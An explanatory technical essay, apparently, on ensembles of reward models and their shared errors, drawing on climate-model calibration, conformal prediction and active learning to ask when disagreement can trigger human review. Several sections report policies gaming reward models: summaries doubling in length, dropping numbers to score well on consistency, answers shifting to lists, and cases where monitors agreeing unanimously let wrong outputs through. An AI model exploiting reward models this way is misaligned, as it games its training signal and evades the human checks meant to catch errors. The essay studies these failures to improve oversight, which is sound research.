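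To get around the proof, a developer needs either evidence of true quality from outside the ensemble (an anchor) or an extra assumption about the errors. Assuming that the members err independently would be enough, but that assumption is in doubt. Adding a model from another lineage may help, because if it doesn't make the shared error, its scores will differ from the rest. The developer then knows there is an error, but still can't tell from the scores whether the new model or the others are wrong.

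### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found shared errors experimentally in 2023. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of how helpful a chatbot's replies were. In the third, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with the news article it summarized.

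On familiar data, the 25 models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for the Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for factual consistency.

The researchers then used each model to pick the best of several new responses, and scored its picks with the other models. As expected, the model that made the picks scored them highest. Models from the same pretraining run also rated them highly, but models from other runs rated them markedly lower. This gap remained in the largest models, which suggests that reward models inherit some of their errors from pretraining, so that models from the same run overrate the same responses.

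Training a policy with reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores made pairs of reward models increasingly disagree about how to rank the policy's summaries. Disagreement grew most when the KL penalty was weak and when the two reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Varied pretraining produced more varied errors and, as expected, better ensembles. When the largest reward models chose among summaries, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run and 90% with five models from different runs. In reinforcement learning, the policy's score sometimes rose while true quality, as estimated by a still larger reward model, fell. This happened most often with single models, and only at the smallest size with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

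That larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to check, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles, but they also showed quality falling in more cases as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the check based on the same data had been too favourable.

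### Failures that survived averaging

To examine the remaining errors, the researchers compared policies trained on an ensemble's average score with policies trained on the individual scores of its five members, which came from different pretraining runs.

| Task | Effect of training on the ensemble's average | Pattern in the human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Answers in the form of a list rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists |
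| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post doubled | Raters slightly preferred copying |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | The training data had no comparisons |

The changes in summaries appeared with the ensemble and with every member. Lists reached about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. They stayed below that level with the other two, but including those two members' scores in the average did not prevent the rise.

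Raters had not favoured lists, so their preferences don't justify how many the policies produced. Still, a list isn't always a bad answer, and nobody asked people whether these lists were worse. The factual summaries are a clearer failure. Leaving out every number makes a numerical error unlikely, so a summary can score well for consistency while telling the reader very little. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this was because all the models had learned the same simple strategy.

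Their conclusion was less hopeful than that of Coste and colleagues, who found ensembles effective against overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues used labels from a model rather than from people, and did not look for particular failures of this kind.

Later work also found that ensembles help without removing shared errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on 29 items. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school-level maths problems, where the right answer is known. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and at least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score from the judges gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. In another test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they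 measured errors against another AI judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all the others share.

Even the correlation between every pair of members doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong together. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof of this by Josef Chen (2026), and a small example makes the point. Two panels of three members choose between two answers, on four equally common kinds of question:

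| Kind of question | Members of panel 1 that are wrong | Members of panel 2 that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each member is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. The effective number, which depends on correlations between pairs, is therefore three for both. Yet panel 1's unanimous verdicts are always right, and panel 2's are always wrong. Testing the fourth premise therefore requires checking directly how often unanimous verdicts are correct.

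### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors begin with the raters. Hurried raters may mistake length for thoroughness or prefer answers that flatter them. Suppose flattery is worth as much to raters as half a point of quality. A flattering answer then wins 62% of comparisons against an equally good plain one, and it still wins 55% when the plain answer is 0.3 points better. Every reward model trained on these choices learns the half-point bonus. Changing the random seed or the pretrained model doesn't remove it, because the models have correctly learned what the raters chose.

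Other shared errors come from chance patterns in the data. Good answers in a set of comparisons may happen to use more technical words, even if no rater cares about them, and every member trained on that set can learn to favor such words. Pretraining data can have the same effect. The five pretraining runs in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues used different samples of text, but all the samples came from one collection.

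Members may also extend a correct pattern beyond the data in the same wrong way. Suppose the summaries in the comparisons are 100 to 150 characters long, and the longest beat the shortest 60% of the time because they include more of the important points. That corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If the reward models learn that score rises in a straight line with length, they will score a 300-character summary 1.62 points above a 100-character one and predict that people would prefer it 83% of the time. But no rater has seen a summary that long, and the extra text might be repetition. The members will still largely agree, because they all fit a straight line. If their slopes differ by about 5%, their predictions of the 1.62-point advantage will differ by only about 0.08.

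Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in the training data, but they tend to underestimate it far from those data. Reinforcement learning moves a policy's outputs that far away, where all the reward models may be wrong in the same way. The explanation fits the summaries especially well, because raters only slightly preferred longer summaries, yet this preference led the policy to double their length.

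### Adding members to a biased ensemble

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026), treats the members of an ensemble as independent draws from one training procedure, such as runs with different random seeds. It defines r̄ as a response's average score over all possible runs of that procedure. The paper proves that as the number of members n grows, the true quality of the policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches that of the policy trained on r̄. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many members halve it.

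If r̄ equals true quality, the ensemble approaches the best result that training with the given KL penalty can achieve. But if every run has the same bias, r̄ has it too, and the ensemble approaches the policy that scores best on this biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues connect this with the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, in which averaging removed the members' independent errors but left the ones they shared.

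To put numbers on it, suppose that a plain answer is truly one point better than a flattering one, but the training procedure on average rates the flattering answer one point higher. Individual runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point. The policy starts out giving the two answers equally often, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. Training on true quality would raise the plain answer's share to 73%. Training on the ensemble's average gives these shares, within one standard deviation:

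| Members | Share of plain answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% to 50% |
| 5 | 19% to 37% |
| 500 | 26% to 28% |
| No limit | 27% |

A developer who repeated the process with 500 new ensemble members would get almost the same policy, and might take this stability as evidence that the policy was right.

The theorem also indicates that changing the procedure that produces the members could help. If half of them learned from raters who were not swayed by flattery, and so rated the plain answer one point higher on average, the ensemble's average would be neutral and the plain answer's share would rise to about 50%, still well short of 73%. But the two halves would differ by two points on average, which would give a system that monitors disagreement a reason to consult a person.

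## Checking disagreement against outside evidence

Scores alone can't reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share, so anyone who treats disagreement as uncertainty has to compare it with outside evidence. The spread of scores must be about as large as the errors, and wider on the outputs where the errors are larger. An ensemble can meet one of these conditions without the other. If its members always differ by about a point and its average is typically wrong by about a point, the spread is the right size but doesn't help anyone choose which outputs to send to a human.

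### Comparing spread with past errors

Weather forecasters can run the simplest test every day. They record how widely an ensemble's forecasts of tomorrow's temperature differ, wait a day, and record the error of the average forecast. After a few thousand forecasts, they group the days by spread and work out the typical error in each group. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the typical error of the average of n members should be √(1 + 1/n) times the spread, or 1.10 times for five members. Here are invented results for two ensembles:

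| Spread that day | Expected error | Error of ensemble A | Error of ensemble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.55°C | 0.6°C | 1.6°C |
| 1°C | 1.1°C | 1.1°C | 1.6°C |
| 2°C | 2.2°C | 2.1°C | 1.7°C |

Forecasters can rely on the spread of ensemble A. Ensemble B is about equally wrong whether its members agree or not.

Climate scientists can't yet check projections for 2100, so they have to test their models against the past. Abramowitz and colleagues note that good observations often cover 60 years or less. The climate also varies chaotically, and scientists have only one record of it, so a gap between the models and the observations may be partly due to chance.

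### Rank histograms

A rank histogram tests whether observations behave like another member of the ensemble. For a five-member ensemble, a scientist sorts the members' values at each place and notes where the observation falls: below all five, in one of the four gaps between them, or above all five. If the observation is like another member, each of these six positions is equally likely. With 600 places, the counts might look like this:

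| Observations in each position, lowest to highest | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | The spread is about right |
| 220, 50, 30, 30, 50, 220 | The spread is too narrow |
| 20, 80, 200, 200, 80, 20 | The spread is too wide |
| 250, 150, 90, 60, 30, 20 | The members are mostly too high |

Annan's evidence that the real climate resembles one more model came from counts of this kind, which are easy to misread. If the models are all too warm in the tropics and all too cold near the poles, the combined counts pile up at both ends. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that such regional biases can look like a spread that is too narrow. Evenly distributed counts can also mislead. A forecaster who gave the same wide range of temperatures every day of July would get an even histogram over many years, but the range would not show which days were hard to predict.

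### Treating one model as the truth

Scientists can test a method on the future if they let a model stand in for the real world. Abramowitz and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulation of the past as if it were the observations.
2. Use that past to weight the remaining models or select among them.
3. Predict the removed model's future from the weighted or selected models, and compare the error with that of the full, unweighted ensemble.
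4. Repeat with each model in turn as the truth.

Abramowitz and colleagues report that Herger and co-authors used this test on a method for selecting climate models. Selecting models whose average best matched typical temperatures from 1956 to 2013 also improved predictions for 2013 to 2100. Selecting by the temperature trend instead improved the fit to the past but not the predictions for the future. The test can therefore reveal, before anyone relies on a method, that it fits the evidence well but fails at its intended task.

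The test is too easy if the ensemble contains near-copies of the model treated as the truth, because the method will pick them. Scientists can remove obvious copies, but they can't remove biases common to all the models. If every model leaves out the same process, each will predict the others well but the real climate badly. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call success in this test necessary but not sufficient.

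Reward-model researchers use a version of this test when they treat a large reward model as the true measure of quality. Their version has the same weakness, which Eisenstein and colleagues found in a judge trained on the same comparisons as the models it checked.

### Weighting by performance and independence

If some models are better than others and some are near-copies, giving each an equal vote seems wrong. A common formula handles both problems:

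weight of model i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/a²) / (1 + sum over other models j of exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/b²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The numerator gives more weight to models close to the observations, and the denominator reduces the weight of models that are similar to other models. If three models perform equally well and two are identical, the identical models get a quarter of the weight each and the third gets half. The scientist has to choose a and b, which set how small these distances must be to count as close.

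Weighting models by performance alone can do harm. Abramowitz and colleagues report that Herger and co-authors found that choosing models only by performance can give a worse average than choosing them at random. By the formula for correlated errors, this can happen when the best models make similar errors. For example, if the five best models are versions of one another, each with an error variance of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.9, their average has an error variance of 0.74. Five models chosen at random might each have an error variance of 1 but a correlation of only 0.3, which would give their average an error variance of 0.44. A developer who keeps the five reward models with the highest benchmark accuracy takes the same risk, especially if all five come from one pretrained model.

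Which models are selected also depends heavily on the details of the method. Herger and co-authors got different selections when they changed the variable, the measure of fit or even the set of temperature observations. Abramowitz and colleagues advise against weighting models without testing the weights on data that wasn't used to set them. For general use, they suggest taking one model from each institution, then removing copies submitted by different institutions and adding any clearly distinct models from the same institution. They expect this rule to work less well as institutions share more of their models.

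### The climate models that warmed too fast

Climate scientists had to decide how far to trust the spread between models in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6). *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* reports that climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 of the new models, a wider range than before, and exceeded 4.5°C in ten of them. Sensitivity rose mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned or shrank more as the simulated planet warmed, and so reflected less sunlight. In some models, this change came from work to make those clouds match satellite observations better. That work had apparently made the models' overall warming less realistic.

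The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did not use the raw range. In its sixth assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, based the estimate on four lines of evidence:

| Evidence | Climate sensitivity, very likely range |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the physical processes | 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Warming since measurements began | Above 1.8°C |
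| Climates of the distant past | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 1.5 to 5°C |
| All four combined | 2 to 5°C |

The combined evidence gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across many models, between climate sensitivity and something scientists can observe. For example, models with higher sensitivity tend to simulate faster warming since the 1970s, so the observed warming indicates which sensitivities are plausible. This method needs widely differing models to reveal the relationship, but it is the observation that narrows the range of plausible sensitivities.

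Forster and colleagues left out the raw values because the models already contribute to all four lines of evidence, share code, and may have common biases. The four lines aren't fully independent either, so Forster and colleagues widened the range from emergent constraints to allow for models reused across studies. They considered it improbable that all four lines were biased in the same direction.

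They also compared the hot models directly with observations. Warming since 1850 didn't distinguish them from the other models, presumably because some combine a high sensitivity with strong cooling from air pollution, and the two errors cancel. These errors have cancelled less since the 1970s, and over that period models with a sensitivity above 5°C generally simulated more warming than was observed. The few of them that simulated the last ice age or two ancient warm periods also didn't match the temperatures that scientists have reconstructed.

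The IPCC's sixth assessment halved the width of the likely range for climate sensitivity, which the fifth had put at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Over the same period, the raw range of the models grew by almost half. If the models' spread measures scientists' uncertainty, it is hard to explain why the spread grew while the uncertainty shrank.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that the choice lowered the IPCC's assessed projections for 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C relative to the plain average of the models, depending on emissions. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warn that studies of local or extreme weather still often use that plain average. As a shortcut, they suggest keeping only models that warm by 1.4 to 2.2°C by the time carbon dioxide doubles in a standard experiment. This reproduces the IPCC's global projections but discards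 40% of the models. Carbon Brief recommends keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, because the evidence doesn't exclude a climate sensitivity above 5°C.

### Testing the uncertainty of reward models

Developers can check reward models against people's choices if they pay to collect those choices. They could even make a rank histogram by recording where the share of people who prefer an answer falls among the ensemble members' predictions, but this takes many raters for each pair of answers. If 60% of all people prefer answer A, the share in a sample of ten has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so it will often fall outside the range of five similar predictions by chance. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so developers usually group pairs by predicted probability and check that, for instance, people chose A in about 70% of the pairs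 where the model predicted 70%.

*RewardUQ* also puts an interval around each response's average score and counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. If answer A scores 2.0 ± 0.3 and answer B scores 1.0 ± 0.4, the lowest plausible score for A is 1.7 and the highest for B is 1.4, so the prediction that A is better counts as confident. If the human label favours B, that prediction is a confident error. These errors are more dangerous than unconfident ones in a system that asks for help only when it is unsure, because the system won't ask for help with them.

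Three of the four methods compared measure disagreement between members: 20 small scoring networks on one frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, and 20 dropout passes. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, trains a single final layer and calculates how far its weights could move without contradicting the training comparisons. In the earlier example where accuracy and confident tone always coincided, this method would assign high uncertainty to an accurate but hesitant answer, though the exact amount would depend on the prior.

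*RewardUQ* trained these methods on three sets of comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the small scoring networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model and its size mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with one already trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than with a general-purpose one. Increasing the model's size helped less and less because larger models were more often overconfident.

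To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines confident successes and confident errors in one score:

score = confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

The score has a drawback for systems that act on agreement. Consider two ensembles that each judge 110 comparisons:

| | Cautious ensemble | Bold ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 40 | 70 |
| Unsure and right | 60 | 30 |
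| Confident and wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure and wrong | 8 | 5 |
| *RewardUQ* score | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Share of confident predictions that are wrong | 4.8% | 6.7% |

The bold ensemble scores better even though it makes more than twice as many confident errors. That may suit someone who wants to save annotators' time, but not someone who wants to prevent harmful answers.

*RewardUQ* tested the methods outside any training loop, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore show how often confident predictions were wrong on a fixed benchmark, but not what happens once a policy has learned to produce answers that score well. Starting from a trained reward model has an advantage, but it may also have a drawback, because every ensemble member then inherits that model's mistakes.

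### Anchors and their own errors

Three main kinds of outside evidence can reveal an error that the reward models share. In a human audit, careful people judge a random sample of outputs. An audit can cover almost any subject, but it is slow, and the auditors can miss the same errors as the raters who trained the models. An exact check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a program's tests, is reliable and takes little effort, but it only works for tasks with checkable answers. A held-out judge is an AI model from outside the ensemble. It can score large numbers of outputs on any subject, but it may share the ensemble's mistakes.

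An audit has to include outputs on which the reward models agree, because checking only disputed outputs gives no information about the error rate among unanimous verdicts. If a developer checks 299 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts and finds no errors, that rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Errors in the anchor itself can distort the result. Suppose that every judge in an ensemble correctly gives an answer 7 points and a careless auditor gives it 5. All the judges then appear to be 2 points too high, as if they shared an error. More generally, if an output's true quality is q and the anchor reports q + η, where η is the anchor's own error, then

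apparent error of the ensemble's average = ē − η

where ē is the average's real error. If η is unrelated to ē, the variance of the apparent error is Var(ē) + Var(η). The disagreement between the judges stays the same, so all the anchor's noise looks like error that the judges have in common.

Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this illusion with two anchors. The developer calculates the apparent error once with each anchor and multiplies the two results:

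(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's error, the last three terms average zero over many outputs. Only ē² remains, and its average is the variance the developer wants. Afrin and Shihab tested this in a simulation of four judges whose average had a true error variance of 0.625:

| Variance of each anchor's error | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
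|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The method depends on the anchors making unrelated errors. If both overrate the same answers, η₁η₂ no longer averages to zero and part of the illusion returns. A worse failure, in the opposite direction, occurs when both anchors overrate flattery as much as the ensemble does. The ensemble's high scores for flattery then look correct, and the estimate comes out too low.

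Real anchors can disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, as anchors for the same sets of answers. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 on school-level maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. The maths answers could also be checked exactly. Among problems where at least one answer was correct, the two anchors ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the ensemble they were meant to check. The anchors were only slightly better than the models under test, and where no exact check existed, there was no way to tell which anchor to believe. Afrin and Shihab therefore confirm the two-anchor method only in their simulation.

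Guaranteeing a limit on the ensemble's error also requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit that holds with a stated probability, and applied it to the maths problems with 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was too loose to be useful. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, and they estimate that making it as small as the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

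### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a general method for turning a model's rough measure of uncertainty into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. It doesn't require the measure to be any good. For a reward ensemble it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 outputs whose quality a careful panel has measured, as an advantage over a reference answer to the same prompt. The ensemble's scores must use the same comparison, so that each member's arbitrary constant cancels.
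2. For each output, divide the error of the ensemble's average by the spread between members.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3.2.
4. Give each new output an interval of 3.2 times its spread on either side of the average. An output with an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2 gets an interval from 0.36 to 1.64.

The interval contains the true quality at least 90% of the time if the new output comes from the same source as the other 99. As with the rank histogram, this is because the new output's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and 90 of those places are within the limit. The outside evidence determines how much error a given spread represents. If the spread predicts error poorly, the intervals become wider but remain valid.

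The guarantee applies to the average over all outputs, not to each kind of output. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers are flattering. The intervals might contain the true quality of 98% of the other answers but only 18% of the flattering ones, because all the ensemble's members score flattery too highly. The intervals still contain the true quality of 90% of all answers. If reinforcement learning then raises the share of flattering answers to 60%, that figure falls to 50%, although neither the ensemble nor the intervals have changed.

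Picking the highest-scoring of several answers breaks the coverage guarantee even without any training. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, their scores have independent errors and equal spreads, and each score has a 5% chance of being so high that the true quality lies below its interval. Best-of-16 picks the answer with the most overestimated score, so its interval fails if any of the 16 scores is that high. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

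A developer can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that have become more common, but the weighted set carries less information. In the flattery example, each flattering answer would count 6 times and every other answer 0.44 times, so 100 calibration examples would carry about as much information as 26 unweighted ones. If the policy produces a kind of answer that the calibration set doesn't contain, weighting can't help, and the developer has to collect new judgements. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees for a search that adapts to earlier scores depend on a similar condition, that the limits on the ensemble's errors still hold after everything the search has already tried. They say this condition can fail while a policy is being trained.

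### Training members to disagree

A developer can try to deliberately make ensemble members disagree on inputs that the training data don't cover. Randomised priors do this with fixed random networks. *RewardUQ* uses a simpler method, penalising each member for moving away from its own random starting weights so that training doesn't make the members too similar. With the small scoring networks, the best penalty strength varied widely across the ten starting models, from zero for two of them to the largest value tried for several others. *RewardUQ* chose these strengths using held-out comparisons from the training dataset, which may be a poor guide to unfamiliar outputs.

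A more direct method gives the members unlabelled pairs of answers and rewards them for disagreeing about them, while still requiring them to fit the labelled comparisons:

training penalty = average error on labelled comparisons − λ × disagreement on unlabelled pairs

In the example of accuracy and tone, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the labelled data. In an ordinary ensemble, every member has both weights close to 1. With the new penalty, one member might move to weights of 1 + d for accuracy and 1 − d for tone, and another to the reverse. Both still fit every labelled comparison perfectly, but they disagree about whether an accurate, hesitant answer is better than a confident error.

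The objection to randomised priors applies here too, because the designer decides how much the members disagree. With d at 0.5, one member gives the accurate answer a 73% chance of winning and the other gives it 27%. With d at 2, the chances are 98% and 2%. Without a limit, the reward for disagreement would keep increasing d. The spread can therefore show where the comparisons allow different values, but its size does not measure how uncertain anyone should be. The method can also produce false alarms, because members will learn to disagree about unlabelled pairs on which every sensible person would agree.

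A developer can check whether d is reasonable only by asking people to judge some of the unlabelled pairs. If 90% of those people prefer the accurate answer, the developer learns that accuracy should get more weight. Training every member on those judgements would then help more than using them to adjust d.

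## Asking a human when the models disagree

When reward models disagree about an output, a system can ask a person. It can use the answer to train the reward models or to stop a bad output before it does harm. Most experiments have studied training, where choosing questions by disagreement has helped in some settings but not others. Preventing harm is more demanding, because if all the models agree on a bad output, the system lets it through without asking anyone.

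### Query by committee

The method goes back to query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes a simple version for yes-or-no questions:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. Pick two hypotheses at random from those that fit every answer so far.
3. If the two hypotheses disagree about the example, ask a person for the right answer. Otherwise skip it.

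Each answer then rules out at least one hypothesis, and the questions tend to split the remaining hypotheses roughly in half. Suppose a rater accepts summaries up to some maximum length, and there are 1,024 possible limits. Asking each time about the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in ten questions. Ten questions about random lengths would typically leave about 170 possible limits.

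The original method assumed error-free answers, as *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) notes. People's choices between responses are noisy, so a developer has to distinguish questions that divide the ensemble's members from questions on which every member predicts a coin toss. A common measure does this by subtraction:

expected information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

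Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when the chances are even. If every member gives answer A a 50% chance of winning, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the members are both 1 bit, so the expected information is zero. If half the members give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The expected information is then 0.53 bits, because the rater's choice will be strong evidence against half of the members.

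### Robots, games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among reward models to choose which questions to ask people about simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and an ensemble of three reward models learned from their choices. The researchers sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. With 700 human answers per task, the system learned eight robot tasks almost as well as with the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed.

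Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen questions. According to Gleave and Irving, choosing questions by disagreement helped in around three quarters of the tasks. It made performance worse in some others. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation and would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. Reward models can disagree strongly about clips that make little difference to what the robot should do.

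The timing of the questions also mattered. When all the questions were asked at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong without learning to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward models had captured only part of the true reward, and nobody was asked about the new behaviour.

Gleave and Irving had less success with summaries of Reddit posts. Their program drew 16 comparisons from an existing dataset, revealed the human label for the one it rated most informative, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three ratings: the variance of the members' predictions, the uncertainty of a prediction regardless of its cause, and the score given by one randomly picked member. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

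The comparisons might all have been about equally informative, or disagreement might have been a poor guide to error. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from that model's predicted probabilities, so they could measure each ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more disputed of two comparisons has the larger error about 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

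Even this test favoured the ensemble, because the oracle had learned from the same raters and any mistake it picked up from them counted as correct. The correlation therefore measures only how well disagreement tracks estimation error.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but the members stay close to it, which limits how much they can differ. They suggest pretraining several models, and they found some evidence that ensembles with thousands of members might do better. They also caution that they tested only one fairly narrow task, and that generating new pairs might produce more informative questions than picking them from an existing dataset.

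### Later attempts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) studied the same Reddit comparisons in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* and found another cause. Developers have to send questions to raters in batches, and a program that selects the most disputed comparisons picks many similar ones. About 30% of the comparisons in such a batch repeated a prompt. Once a rater has answered one of several similar comparisons, the others add little information.

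Their remedy adds a second term to the score of each comparison, which favours prompts unlike those already chosen. The reward models then needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice on the Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text that wasn't in their training. Disagreement alone again did no better than random choice on Reddit, but it did help on the news articles. All the reward models were small networks on top of the same frozen language model, so disagreement can help choose questions even when the models share an origin.

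The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). Their system combined 100 small scoring networks with fixed random ones, as in the randomised priors described earlier. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and requested feedback on the pair for which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The least disputed was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and feedback on that pair would have taught the reward model almost nothing.

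With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every batch of answers, which helped even when the questions were random. A larger reward model stood in for people, both making the choices and scoring the results. The experiment shows that disagreement can help a system learn one model's judgments quickly, but it doesn't show how well those judgments represent what people value.

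Other recent results are mixed. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) updated a probability distribution over a reward model's parameters after each answer, and needed fewer answers than other Bayesian methods on simulated control tasks. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on comparisons. They found that active selection was barely better than choosing questions at random, and it made each round about 20 times slower. They measured uncertainty from a single policy rather than an ensemble, so their result is evidence against active selection in general more than against using disagreement to select questions. Their method did prevent some training runs of one small model from losing much of its general ability.

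### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertain cases can also go to a stronger model instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. The reward model compares two responses and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. Xu and colleagues use distance because a stronger judge may be able to make up for gaps in the reward model's training, but can't do much about questions on which people disagree.

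They tested the arrangement on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to mislead reward models with differences in style:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| 44%, chosen at random | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| 44%, the most uncertain | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| All | 88.1% | 95.7% |

Choosing the uncertain pairs clearly worked better than choosing at random, but the last two rows show that many mistakes went unnoticed. In maths, the judge alone was right 12 percentage points more often than the combined system. This means that on at least 12% of the maths pairs, the reward model seemed certain enough not to consult the judge, but was wrong where the judge would have been right. That may be acceptable for a system that saves computing time during training, but it would be alarming if each pair were a decision about whether to delete someone's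 files.

### What a question is worth

When a system asks questions only to learn, failing to ask one does little damage, because the system will probably learn the same thing from a later comparison and need only a few extra labels. When the question is a safeguard, failing to ask it means the system takes the wrong action.

Suppose a question costs 1 and a wrong action costs 100. If the action has a probability p of being wrong and a person would always notice, proceeding costs 100p on average. Asking is cheaper whenever

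100 × p > 1

that is, whenever the chance of error is above 1%. An ensemble can save money by staying silent only on outputs where its error rate is below that.

Kohli's nine language-model judges, whose unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time, fell far short. Proceeding on a unanimous verdict would cost about 9 on average, nine times the price of a question. Applied to all 1,000 items in that experiment, with the human majority taken as correct, the costs are:

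| When the system asks | Questions | Wrong actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 280 | 28,000 |
| On 681 items chosen at random | 681 | 89 | about 9,600 |
| Whenever at least one judge dissents | 681 | 29 | 3,581 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

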